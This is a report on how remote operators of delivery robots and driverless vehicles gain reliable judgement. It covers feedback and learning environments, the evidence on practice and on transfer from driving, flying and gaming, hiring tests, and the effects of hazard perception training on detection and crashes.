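*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) had already suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of expert. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied experts in unchanging subjects such as physics. Kahneman and Klein list the occupations that Shanteau reviewed.

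| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

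Shanteau found that experts did well where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and they had plenty of experience. They also did better when what they were judging didn't change. Remote operators have to judge streets that keep changing, which makes reliable intuition less likely, although test pilots do well in a changing environment.

The list is only a rough guide, because every occupation includes many tasks. Auditors may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe sports experts who can estimate a team's winning margin accurately but cannot say which teams will beat the estimate. An operator might be good at telling whether a wheel is stuck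 but poor at telling whether a passer-by will move out of the way. A company should therefore check each kind of judgement separately.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Experience can teach the wrong lesson even when valid cues exist. Decision researcher Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to what the person did, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. He gives the example of a New York hospital doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. The doctor felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill, and his predictions always came true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease.

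Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the cases people learn from with the cases they later judge. They call the environment kind if the two match apart from random variation. To illustrate mismatches, they describe a manager who uses a test to choose staff. The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Those who passed may do well because they were given good mentors, and the next year's applicants may be weaker without the manager knowing.

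More experience may not correct such errors, because each new case can have the same distortion. An operator who learned how pedestrians behave on a campus full of delivery robots could misjudge pedestrians in a city where the robots are new, even after thousands of campus trips.

Unpredictable events and bad feedback need different remedies. If no visible sign predicts whether a passer-by will move, training cannot help, and the company needs a cautious rule for every such case. If signs exist but operators never find out whether they read them correctly, the company can improve the feedback.

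### How feedback misleads

Late feedback is hard to connect to the decision that caused it. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency doctors see the immediate result of a treatment but often not the long-term one, which also depends on what other doctors do later. Similarly, an operator might steer a robot round a hole, hand back control and switch to another robot. If the first robot gets stuck two minutes later because of the new route, a colleague may take the call, and the operator who chose the route won't find out that it failed.

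Sometimes feedback never comes. A clinical psychologist may never find out for certain whether a diagnosis was correct. A remote assistant whose advice the vehicle's software rejects has the same problem, because nobody sees what would have happened if the vehicle had followed it.

Feedback that comes only for some decisions can be worse than none, because it looks like evidence of skill. Suppose 100 robots stop at narrow gaps, 80 of which are wide enough to pass through. An operator uses a sign unrelated to the gap's width, such as the colour of the barrier, to send 50 robots through and keep the other 50 waiting for a field crew. On average, the results would be as follows.

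| | Sent through | Kept waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Gap was wide enough | 40 | 40 |
| Gap was too narrow | 10 | 10 |
| What the operator sees | 80% success | Nothing |

The operator seems to be right 80% of the time, but would have done just as well choosing which robots to send by coin toss. Only the second column, which the operator never sees, shows this.

People's own actions can distort the record further. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) gives the example of a waiter who provides better service to customers expected to tip well. Good service itself brings bigger tips, so the waiter's predictions seem correct. The waiter could test them by giving some expected good tippers poor service and some expected poor tippers good service, but might lose money.

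A company can't send robots into gaps that its operators think are too narrow, but it can ask field crews to measure a random sample of those gaps. It can also show operators what happened to each robot in the minutes after they handed it back. Both would give operators information they don't get from the job itself.

### Why confidence grows anyway

Einhorn and Hogarth describe their 1978 model, in which people judge cases, act on their judgements and see only some of the results. Under a wide range of conditions, these people become overconfident in poor judgement and stay that way. They take their successes as evidence of skill, although the successes come from a high base rate (for example, most gaps being wide enough) or from the effects of their own actions.

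People also tend to remember how often something happened rather than how often it could have happened. An operator who succeeds 80% of the time may have 40 successes to remember after a month and 4,000 after some years, and so may feel more competent even though the success rate has not changed.

Confidence depends more on whether the evidence is consistent than on how good it is. An operator who sees the same dark patch on three cameras may feel surer that it is wet cement, even though a shadow would produce the same three images. Operators cannot tell from the feeling alone whether an intuition is skilled or a guess. Hogarth and Soyer (2016) write in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* that people are usually unaware and uncritical of the conditions in which they learned.

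Colleagues may not correct the error either. In Sah's (2013) experiments, confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate they were. When that information was unavailable or costly, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. In a control room that doesn't track outcomes, the operators who sound most confident may therefore be the ones who train recruits.

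Good feedback can keep confidence in line with accuracy. Larrick and Feiler report that when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In many other kinds of judgement, people who are 90% sure are right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters make a prediction every day and find out within a day whether it was right.

### How many cases a cue takes to learn

Even with perfect feedback, a few cases say little about how reliable a cue is. If a cue is right with probability p, and an operator sees n independent cases, the standard error of the observed validity is

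√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is roughly how far a cue's accuracy in the operator's record is likely to be from its true accuracy. For a cue that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/16), or 0.10, after 16 cases and 0.04 after 100. After 16 cases, the record could easily show 70% or 90%. Halving the error takes four times as many cases.

Rare cues take a long time to learn. Suppose a cue appears in one request out of 200 and an operator handles 40 requests per shift. The operator will see it about once every five shifts. Seeing 16 cases therefore takes 80 shifts, and seeing 100 takes 500, which is more than two years of full-time work. If the operator finds out what happened in only a quarter of the cases, the operator learns only four outcomes in the first 80 shifts, and the error is 0.20.

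Very small samples also produce false certainty. A cue that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of being right in all of the first four cases, so the operator may come to think it never fails. A cue that is right only half the time has a 6% chance of doing the same, so an operator who notices 20 such cues can expect about one of them to be right all four times.

As with the tilted horizon, the operator also has to compare cases with and without the sign, which adds to the error. With 16 of each, and a true success rate of 80% in both, the standard error of the difference is 14 percentage points, so a useless sign could easily seem informative.

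Very strong cues are much easier to learn. Kahneman and Klein note that a child does not need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. For weaker or rarer cues, the company can pool its operators' cases. Fifty operators who have each seen a sign four times together have 200 cases, which reduces the error to about 0.03. But pooling reduces only random error. If all 50 operators see outcomes only for the robots they sent through, the pooled record will be precise but misleading.

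### What hours of practice can prove

Companies often use hours on the job as evidence of skill. The popular belief that 10,000 hours make an expert comes from a 1993 study of musicians by Anders Ericsson and colleagues. By age 20, the best violinists had done more than 10,000 hours of deliberate practice, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished. Ericsson's team defined deliberate practice as structured activity designed specifically to improve performance, which excludes most ordinary work.

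*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of how practice relates to performance. The average correlation was 0.35, so differences in practice accounted for 12% of the variance in performance. At that correlation, about 61 of every 100 people with above-average practice would also perform above average, compared with 50 if practice made no difference. The results varied widely between fields.

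| Field | Results combined | People | Variance explained by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% |
| Sport | 60 | 2,633 | 18% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | Less than 1% |

The figure for professions is the most relevant to remote operators but the least certain. The reported correlation of 0.05 and p-value of 0.62 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.25, so practice could explain as much as 6% of the variance. The team published a *Corrigendum* to the paper in 2018, and at least one later account gives the overall figure as 14%.

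Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition only loosely, because Macnamara and colleagues rated how much the situation can change while a person is acting, not how well visible signs predict what will happen.

Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when people estimated their past hours in interviews, but only 5% when they or a computer logged the hours at the time. Skilled people may overestimate how much they have practised, so a company should measure practice from logs rather than from memory.

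According to Progress Focused's *Confirmation of the importance of deliberate practice in the development of excellence* (2020), Ericsson and Kyle Harwell objected that the analysis had counted the wrong kind of practice, because its definition of deliberate practice was much broader than the original one. In a reply to the team's later analysis of sport, Ericsson (2016) criticized it for leaving out two very high correlations (0.87 and 0.92) between performance and individual training led by a coach. He also pointed out that, by the team's own count, 9 of its 52 results did not measure practice alone.

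The objection about definitions is reasonable, since an hour with a coach who corrects mistakes differs from an hour of repetition. The two high correlations are weaker evidence, because at least one came from comparing athletes at different levels of competition. In the 2014 analysis, studies that compared groups like this gave much higher figures (26%) than those that used standardised objective scores (8%).

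Critics still dispute Ericsson's view of deliberate practice. Macnamara and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, accept that measurement error hides some of the effect of practice, but calculate that it cannot account for most of the gap. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether Ericsson's view can be tested. If researchers count practice as deliberate only when it works, no result could contradict the theory.

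Neither side's position supports using time served as proof of expertise. Ericsson argues that hours without a clear goal and good feedback hardly count, while Macnamara and colleagues find that even purposeful practice leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The dispute matters more for how a company divides its budget. The company should put most of the money into better practice if Ericsson is right, but should also spend a good deal on selecting recruits if his critics are.

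### Questions for an auditor

An auditor could put these questions to any operator job, taking each kind of judgement separately:

- Which visible signs predict the outcome, and how much more common is that outcome when the sign is present than when it is absent?
- How many times a year does one operator see each sign, and in how many of those cases does the operator find out what happened?
- How long does that take, and can the operator still connect the result to the decision?
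- Does anyone check what would have happened when an operator told a robot to wait, or when the software rejected the advice?
- Could the operator's own actions have made the prediction come true?
- Have the streets, the robots or their software changed since the operator learned the job?
- When operators say they are 90% sure, how often are they right?

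## Choosing recruits: whether driving, flying or gaming experience carries over

There is little evidence that taxi drivers, pilots or keen gamers make better remote operators, although all of them have practised some of the work elsewhere. A test that resembles the job is probably a safer guide to whom to hire.

### What each background has in common with the job

Transfer means using a skill learned in one setting in a different one. Near transfer is between similar settings, as when a van driver moves to a lorry, and far transfer is between dissimilar ones, as when chess lessons are meant to improve a child's mathematics. Near transfer is much more common. A recruit may need both kinds, because some parts of a remote operator's job resemble what the recruit did before and others don't. The table shows where each background has probably given useful practice.

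| Part of the job | Taxi driver | Pilot of a crewed aircraft | Action gamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules of the road and how people behave there | Yes | Only from driving privately | Only from driving privately |
| Dividing attention between several sources | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Controlling a machine through a screen | No | Partly, when flying on instruments | Yes |
| Managing without motion and touch | No | No | Yes |
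| Making decisions that can hurt someone | Yes | Yes | No |

A remote assistant who only advises a vehicle's software relies mostly on knowledge of the road, so a taxi driver should have a head start. A remote driver also has to control the vehicle while watching the road on a screen, which a taxi driver has never done.

### Licensed drivers still have a lot to learn

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 people learning to drive cars remotely in Las Vegas for Vay, a German company. All had held a driving licence for at least two years and had completed Vay's standard training. A safety driver in the car took over when the remote driver made a mistake. The researchers analysed 183 of these interventions over 14,292 km, or about 1.3 per 100 km. The rate fell sharply over the first 400 km, or about 19 hours at the drivers' average speeds, and then levelled off.

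The improvement may look larger than it was. All 25 drivers contributed to the figures for the first 200 km, but only 16 to those for 500–800 km. If the weaker drivers were more likely to drop out, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. A lower total of interventions also doesn't show which skill improved, because it includes both late braking for signs, which may mean that the driver hadn't noticed them, and drifting out of the lane, which is more likely to be poor control.

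Other results from remote driving suggest that controlling the vehicle was a large part of the difficulty. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, followed 14 remote drivers with at least three years' ordinary driving experience. Harsh braking, acceleration and steering became less common over roughly the first 600 km. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports that people with less than 200 km of experience often misjudged the accelerator. Remote drivers have to judge acceleration and braking mainly from the picture, without the physical sensations they would have in the driver's seat.

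Everyone in these studies could already drive, so the results can't show how much being able to drive helped. A licence is not enough to tell strong recruits from weak ones, since some of the 14 drivers covered ground much more efficiently than others even within their first 200 km.

Local experience may be more useful than general experience. Hans and colleagues note that remote drivers consider knowledge of the streets essential because it helps them anticipate busy areas, complex junctions and weak network coverage. Drivers who had trained on the roads they would drive braked less often and less hard than those who had trained on typical scenarios. However, people with more than 500 km of remote driving experience drove 77% of the distance in the locally trained group and only 9% in the other group, so the difference in braking could come from that experience rather than local knowledge.

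### Gamers and pilots on drone tasks

The US military became interested in gamers because it needed more drone operators than it had pilots to spare. In 2009 and 2011, McKinley and colleagues published comparisons of gamers and pilots on drone tasks. The two groups did about equally well at landing a drone, and both did better than people with neither background. Pilots were better at handling several tasks at once, while gamers were better at finding, identifying and tracking targets.

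*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) tested participants' judgement rather than their ability to control a drone. Fifteen gamers, 15 private pilots, 15 professional pilots and 15 people with no gaming or flying experience watched a 33-minute recording of a simulated drone carrying cargo from Liverpool to Blackpool. The recording stopped at 21 events, and each time participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses. One response was always to leave the drone to its software, and another was always to take manual control. Two experts had agreed on the best response to each event.

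| Group | Average age | Correct decisions out of 21 | Confidence out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flying or gaming experience | 39 | 13.5 | 147 |
| Gamers | 22 | 14.8 | 173 |
| Private pilots | 45 | 15.2 | 159 |
| Professional pilots | 46 | 15.7 | 180 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but groups of 15 are too small to rule out real differences. The reported figures give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 fewer correct decisions by the professionals than by the gamers to 2.6 more. The test also provides little evidence of how fast anyone built situation awareness, because the flight stopped for every decision.

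Wheatcroft and colleagues conclude that gamers were less overconfident, because their confidence matched their accuracy better than other groups' did in the most dangerous events. But each person faced only seven such events, and the pattern was not statistically significant, so it is weak support for recruiting gamers. None of the study's personality scores was related to accuracy, although conscientious people were more confident.

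The clearest evidence for an advantage in situation awareness comes from Potdar and Dattel's *The Transferability of Pilots' Video Gaming Experience to the Skills* (2024). They recruited 62 student pilots who had never flown a drone. Half played action games for at least five hours a week, and half played games for less than one. After a short practice, each student flew a simulated drone through a course of 19 gates. The screen froze six times for questions such as where the next gate was and how much time was left.

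Gamers answered an average of 3.7 of the six questions correctly, compared with 2.8 for the others. Their correct answers took 1.1 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for the others. Gamers crashed as often as the others, but more of them finished the course. The reported statistics imply that 15 of the 31 gamers finished, compared with seven of the 31 others.

But the groups also differed in their mix of men and women, with three women among the gamers and seven among the others. None of the ten women finished. Among the men, 15 of 28 gamers and seven of 24 others finished, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The uneven mix might also have affected the awareness scores. A timed race through gates closely resembles a video game, so the gamers' skills had to carry over only to a similar task. An operator at roadworks has to work out whom a worker is signalling with a raised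 hand, a skill few action games teach.

Other experiments show a similar but inconsistent advantage. Feltman tested 92 students on simplified piloting tasks and found that gamers did better on many of them, as did students who received training, whatever their background. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, 101 people supervised several simulated drones for an hour. Those with more gaming experience did better on a demanding part of the surveillance task, but they also trusted the automation more when the work was hard. That could be a drawback, because operators are needed in case the automation fails.

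### Practice, or the kind of person who plays

None of these comparisons can show that games made anyone better, because people with quick eyes and good spatial skills may enjoy action games more and so play them more. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to randomly assign non-gamers to play either an action game or some other game, then test both groups on a different task.

Meta-analyses of such experiments disagree. In 2018, Benoit Bediou and colleagues found that action gamers scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-gamers on tests of perception, attention and thinking. In training experiments, the benefit was about a third of a standard deviation, which suggests that part of the gamers' advantage was there before they started playing. In the same year, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and a colleague combined a wider range of video game studies and found small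 or no effects, both in comparisons of players with non-players and in training experiments. They concluded that there was no good evidence that games improve general mental abilities.

The reviews covered different games, which explains some of the disagreement. Sala and Gobet's doubts also fit findings on memory training and chess, where people improve at what they practise and little else. But even Bediou's more favourable figures come from laboratory tests, and people who get better at tracking dots on a screen may not get better at understanding a street scene.

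The dispute matters more for training than for hiring. If gamers already had useful abilities before they started playing, a company could still recruit them, but giving its operators games to play would waste their time. When hiring, the company can avoid the question by testing applicants' abilities directly, which would also be fairer to people who don't play. Wheatcroft's gamers were about 22 years old on average and Potdar and Dattel's were nearly all men, so a company that hires for gaming hours may turn away older people and women who would do the job just as well.

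### Moving to a different robot

An experienced operator faces a similar problem of transfer when the company changes its robots. Knowledge of how people behave at roadworks should carry over. Knowledge tied to the old machine may not:

- **Size.** The operator has to relearn which gaps the robot fits through, how it turns and how far it takes to stop. Someone used to a small delivery robot may brake a van too late.
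- **Camera position.** A camera at knee height makes kerbs look large and hides what is behind a parked car, while one on a roof may show over the car but miss the ground beside the wheels. A stabilised camera might also remove the tilted horizon that used to warn of a dropped wheel.
- **Controls.** The same decision may need a different action, and old habits are most likely to interfere when a familiar scene calls for a new movement.

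*Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) compared three ways of controlling a miniature vehicle. Participants set the path and speed together with a steering wheel, as in a car, but entered them separately with a mouse and keyboard or a touchscreen. They preferred separate input but were slower with it, so the controls that suit former drivers are not necessarily the ones operators like best. The study did not test operators who changed devices after months with one, so it can't show how long relearning takes.

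Moving to a robot arm or a humanoid would probably be harder still. The operator has to judge depth and grip without feeling the object, and knowing the rules of the road doesn't help with that. All the driving and gaming studies described here used cars, drones or piloting tasks, so a company shouldn't rely on them to choose operators for robot arms or humanoids.

A company can measure transfer between its own robots by comparing experienced operators with newcomers. If newcomers need N hours to reach the required standard on the new robot and experienced operators need E, the share of training saved is

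(N − E)/N.

For example, if N = 20 and E = 8, experience on the old robot saves 60% of the training. A negative result means old habits do more harm than good. The company should calculate the saving separately for understanding recorded scenes and for controlling the robot, since an operator may keep one skill and have to relearn the other.

### What companies look for

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, described its hiring in a letter to Senator Markey, as did several makers of driverless cars.

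| Company | Driving requirements | Other experience, skills or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | US licence for at least three years, clean record | Tries to hire people with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience who know local driving laws |
| Aurora | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record | Ability to focus and prioritise, attention to detail, communication; has retrained some of its own vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences |
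| Waymo | Licence, at least five years with a clean record | Tests of colour vision and spatial recognition |
| May Mobility | US licence, check of driving history | Experience of remote operations; prefers experience with automated vehicles and a related degree |
| Zoox | Licence, check of driving record | Computer and communication skills |
| Nuro | US licence, clean record | None listed |

Tesla's preference makes sense if knowledge of the road and of local streets carries over. But its operators can also drive a car remotely at low speed, and ride-hailing gives no practice at driving through a screen. Aurora's former vehicle operators presumably know how a lorry behaves and where its software performs poorly, which they would not learn just from getting a commercial licence. A clean record is evidence of care, but only weak evidence of how quickly someone understands an unfamiliar scene.

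Waymo's spatial test is the only listed requirement that measures an ability close to building situation awareness. Armed forces have used spatial tests in selection since the First World War, according to Coyne and colleagues, and the US Navy and Air Force now use one for both crewed and drone aviation. Coyne and colleagues also found that scores on tests of attention control, the ability to ignore conflicting information, correlated with the grades of Navy air traffic control students. Grades don't directly measure job performance, but an operator watching a busy street needs the same ability.

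None of the companies told Markey whether its hiring criteria predict who will do the job well. Some of them should be able to find out by comparing what they knew about each person at hiring with the records they now keep. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, Tesla audits a random selection of requests, and May Mobility keeps a database of its agents' interactions with vehicles.

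### A test that resembles the job

A work sample is a test in which applicants do part of the job. Aerospace Testing International's *US Navy to recruit drone operators using video game* describes a selection game that comes close to this. Players rescue stranded forces against the clock while they follow chat messages, watch their fuel and remember authentication codes. The game tests divided attention, but a street operator also needs to anticipate what people will do.

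As a work sample, applicants for remote assistance could take the same kind of viewing-time test as working operators, including clips of robots that recover without help. They would first need enough practice to get used to the display. Applicants for remote driving would also steer a simulated vehicle with a realistic delay. The company should score understanding and control separately, because a gamer may be good only at control and a taxi driver only at understanding.

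Applicants' first test scores can be misleading. Vay's recruits improved a great deal in about 19 hours of driving, so someone who is ahead on the first day may only be more used to screens. The company could test applicants again after a few hours of practice and see which score better predicts their later work. Testing everyone twice costs more, so it may make sense to retest only those who have passed the basic checks.

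To find out whether the test works, the company should first give it without using the scores to choose recruits. After six months, it would compare the scores with each operator's accuracy, speed and unnecessary interventions on real requests. The people who judge this work should not know the test scores, because the scores could bias their judgments.

If the company hires only high scorers from the start, the test will look worse than it is. Suppose that scores have a correlation of r with job performance among all applicants, and that the spread of scores among those hired is u times the spread among applicants. The correlation among those hired will then be about

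ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the company hires the top half and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of scores among staff will be about 0.6 times that among applicants (u = 0.6). A correlation of 0.5 among applicants will then appear as only about 0.33 among staff. Hiring some people with lower scores, under close supervision, would give a more accurate estimate of the correlation among applicants.

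The company also needs enough operators to tell whether the test works. With 30 operators, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60, so the test could be useless or very good. With 100, the interval is 0.11 to 0.47. A small company might have to pool results from several intakes or share a test with other firms.

A convincing test would predict performance in a new group of recruits, on scenes that weren't used to develop it, and would do so better than the criteria companies already use. A company can check this by recording each recruit's years of driving, flying hours and gaming habits alongside their test score. If gaming hours still help to predict performance among people with the same score, the test is missing something that gamers have, and the company should try to identify it and test for it too.

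## Hazard perception training and its effect on detection, crashes and takeovers

Even well-chosen recruits have to learn which parts of a street scene matter. Hazard perception training, which researchers developed mainly for new drivers, is the best-studied way to teach this. It makes people clearly better at spotting hazards in tests. Whether it also prevents crashes is uncertain, and there is hardly any evidence that it helps people take over from a machine.

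### Learning from a missed hazard

Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a computer course from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, teaches new drivers to look at places that could hide a danger. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, describe a version with nine situations. In one, cars in the left-hand lane hide a pedestrian crossing. In another, a bus blocks the view of a traffic light. The course has three steps:

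1. Learners go through photographs that show the driver's view every few seconds, and click wherever they would look if they were driving. Nobody tells them whether they were right.
2. A diagram introduces each situation, and learners go through the photographs again. If they click on the right place, a red oval marks it. If they miss it twice, the oval appears anyway, with an explanation of the danger.
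3. Learners repeat the test from the first step.

The course takes about 17 minutes, including eight for the second step. *Latent Hazard Anticipation in Young Drivers*, a meta-analysis of such courses, describes the principle as letting learners make a mistake, showing them how to deal with it, and giving them a chance to master the skill. Learners presumably pay more attention to the explanation after making the mistake.

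A company could build the same kind of course from its robots' recordings. If a recruit clicked on the wet cement and the workers at the roadworks but not on the gap behind the lorry, the course would show a plan of the site with a worker about to step out of the gap, and let the recruit try again.

### Predicting what happens next

Other courses use film and ask learners to say what they expect. *Further down the road* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2023) describes a course with "what happens next" exercises. A clip goes black just before the driver would have to brake or swerve to avoid someone. The learner describes any dangerous events that could follow within five seconds, listens to an expert's predictions and then sees what happened. Finally, the learner watches crashes that match the expert's other predictions. This helps because sensible predictions often don't come true, and learners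 who saw only the real ending might dismiss the ones that didn't.

The same course uses expert commentary. Learners watch a filmed drive and talk through what they are monitoring, which signs might point to a hazard and what might happen next. They then watch the drive again with an expert's commentary and compare it with their own. In a commentary, the expert can explain why they are looking at something, which a replay of their eye movements can't show.

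*How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, also lists Act and Anticipate Hazard Perception Training, which relies on repeated exposure. Learners watch many filmed traffic scenes and press a button each time they notice a hazard.

| Method | What learners do | What it should build |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT | Click where they would look, then correct their mistakes | A habit of checking places that could hide someone |
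| What happens next | Predict how a clip will continue | The ability to predict from early signs |
| Expert commentary | Talk through a drive and compare it with an expert's account | Knowledge of what to watch and why |
| Act and Anticipate | Respond to hazards in many different scenes | A larger store of familiar dangerous situations |

All four methods make learners do something, which seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* reports that neither classroom lectures on hazard perception nor simply showing people clips of hazards improved test scores. Recruits who only watch an hour of robot mishaps may therefore learn very little.

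### How much detection improves

*The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), the latest meta-analysis, covers 57 papers, 42 of them on drivers. For drivers, the average benefit was 0.78 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained driver would do better than about 78% of untrained ones. Results varied a good deal with the skill measured and the type of training, and active training improved performance more consistently. The other papers cover cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists, so none of the 57 is about remote operators.

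RAPT also changes where people look. In one study that Thomas and colleagues cite, trained drivers looked at the critical part of a simulated scene 77% of the time, compared with 40% for untrained drivers. On real roads, the figures were 64% and 37%. The improvement also appeared in scenes unlike those in the course, so learners had not just memorised nine places to look. These eye-tracking results don't prove that the drivers understood what they saw.

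Horswill and colleagues measured prediction instead. They randomly assigned Australian drivers under 25 to a course or a waiting list, and 108 stayed long enough to provide results. The course had six half-hour sessions at least a week apart, with 46 exercises and more than 100 clips of real crashes. In the test, participants watched six clips that stopped before anything happened and named as many possible outcomes as they could. An assessor who didn't know which group each participant was in gave a point for each prediction that was on a list drawn up by experts. The table shows the average points per clip, out of a possible 4.33.

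| | Before the course | About 9 days after | About 10 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.23 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Untrained | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.62 |

Trained drivers also did significantly better on clips they had never seen, both after nine days and after ten weeks. This is the more important result for a remote operator, who will rarely see the same scene twice.

The gap on the original clips halved between the two retests, from 0.48 to 0.24 points, mostly because the untrained drivers improved. Horswill and colleagues think these drivers were probably catching up through ordinary driving. But the untrained drivers had also seen the six clips three times by then, so they may just have had more time to think about them. If ordinary driving does explain the improvement, the course mainly taught people sooner what they would have learned anyway. That could still be worth paying for, since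 control-room recruits need to be useful in their first months.

The test might exaggerate the benefit. Participants weren't penalized for wrong predictions, and they practiced describing hazards aloud in 28 of the course's exercises, so they may have learned to list more possibilities. An operator who expects danger everywhere will stop the robot too often. A company that uses this kind of test should therefore also count predictions that the scene doesn't support.

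The reported figures also imply that more people left the course group before the first retest (24 of 73) than left the waiting list (15 of 74). The difference could be due to chance, but if the least interested people dropped out of the course, the results would make it look more effective than it is.

### How long the improvement lasts

People often lose part of what they gain from training, sometimes within days. Horswill and colleagues review earlier courses whose designers later retested new drivers.

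| Course | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction exercises or commentary alone | 1 week | No significant benefit |
| Prediction exercises and commentary together | 1 week | A smaller but significant benefit |
| RAPT, newer version | 1 month | A smaller but significant benefit |
| PALM and ACCEL, two other computer courses | 6 weeks | No overall benefit in a simulator |
| Tablet course based on RAPT | 6 months | A benefit at pedestrian crossings, but not at turns or four-way junctions |
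| RAPT | About 8 months | A benefit on real roads, without significant loss |

These studies differed in their courses, participants and tests, so the table can't show which course has the longest-lasting effects. It does show that a test on the last day of training is a poor predictor of how an operator will perform months later. The test setting matters too. In another study, trained drivers still searched more widely in film clips after three to six months, but no longer did so reliably on the road.

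Horswill and colleagues designed their course to limit forgetting by spacing sessions a week apart and mixing different kinds of exercise. They tested the course only as a whole, so they can't say which feature helped. Prabhakharan and colleagues found that single sessions improved hazard perception more consistently than courses with several sessions. However, they were comparing results from different studies, and they say long-term retention needs more research. A sensible compromise would be a short course followed by a refresher whenever scores on new clips start to drop.

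### Crashes after RAPT

Until 2016, little evidence showed whether hazard perception training made driving safer. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, summarises a 2015 review of 19 training studies with drivers under 21. Hazard perception improved in all 19 studies, but none collected data on crashes.

The agency therefore paid for a much larger study. Thomas and colleagues recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at six licensing offices in California. Each office gave RAPT to everyone who took part one week, and only RAPT's opening test to everyone who took part the next. Assignment was not quite random, but the two groups were closely matched. The researchers then followed the drivers' official crash records for 12 months.

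| | Crashes without RAPT | Crashes with RAPT | Crash rate with RAPT | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 139 | 107 | 24% lower | 5% to 42% lower |
| Women | 87 | 106 | 11% higher | 16% lower to 46% higher |
| Everyone | 226 | 213 | 8% lower | About 24% lower to 11% higher |

The difference across all drivers could easily be due to chance. It was statistically significant for men but not for women. RAPT had no detectable effect on traffic violations or on how soon drivers had their first crash.

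The result for men is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers had planned to compare men and women but had not expected them to differ, and the difference in the training's effect between the sexes was only just significant (p = 0.047). The lower crash rate also came entirely from men aged 17 and 18. Trained 16-year-old men crashed slightly more often than untrained ones (0.096 crashes per driver against 0.080), and it is hard to see why a 17-minute course would help at 17 but not at 16.

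Thomas and colleagues suggest that men may have benefited more because they drive further and faster, or because computer courses suit them better. The study's test scores count against the second explanation, since they show no sign that women learned less. On average, men's scores rose from 2.28 hazards out of nine to 7.08 and women's from 1.66 to 6.45, a gain of about 4.8 for both.

Drivers who did well on the final test crashed about as often as those who did badly. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that, because the test used the same photographs as the training, it may have measured short-term memory for places on a screen. A control room that certifies operators with the scenes they trained on would have the same problem.

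### The British test and a Dutch simulator course

Britain has required learners to pass a hazard perception test since 2002. In 2008, Wells and colleagues linked the test to a 17.4% reduction in new drivers' crash involvement in their first year. This is the best-known evidence that hazard perception matters for safety, but learners were not randomly assigned to take the test, so other differences between the drivers may have contributed to the reduction.

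The British figure also doesn't isolate the effect of a training course, because the test may work by making learners practise, by keeping weaker drivers off the road until they improve, or both. A company could get either effect by requiring recruits to pass a test on unfamiliar clips before they handle live requests.

People who do well on hazard perception tests tend to be safer drivers, according to *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies. Cao and colleagues describe a study in which drivers who failed a hazard perception test were more likely to crash over the following year. But high scorers may also be more careful or more experienced, so raising someone's score won't necessarily make them a safer driver. Austroads calls for more research on how test performance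 relates to road safety in *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety*.

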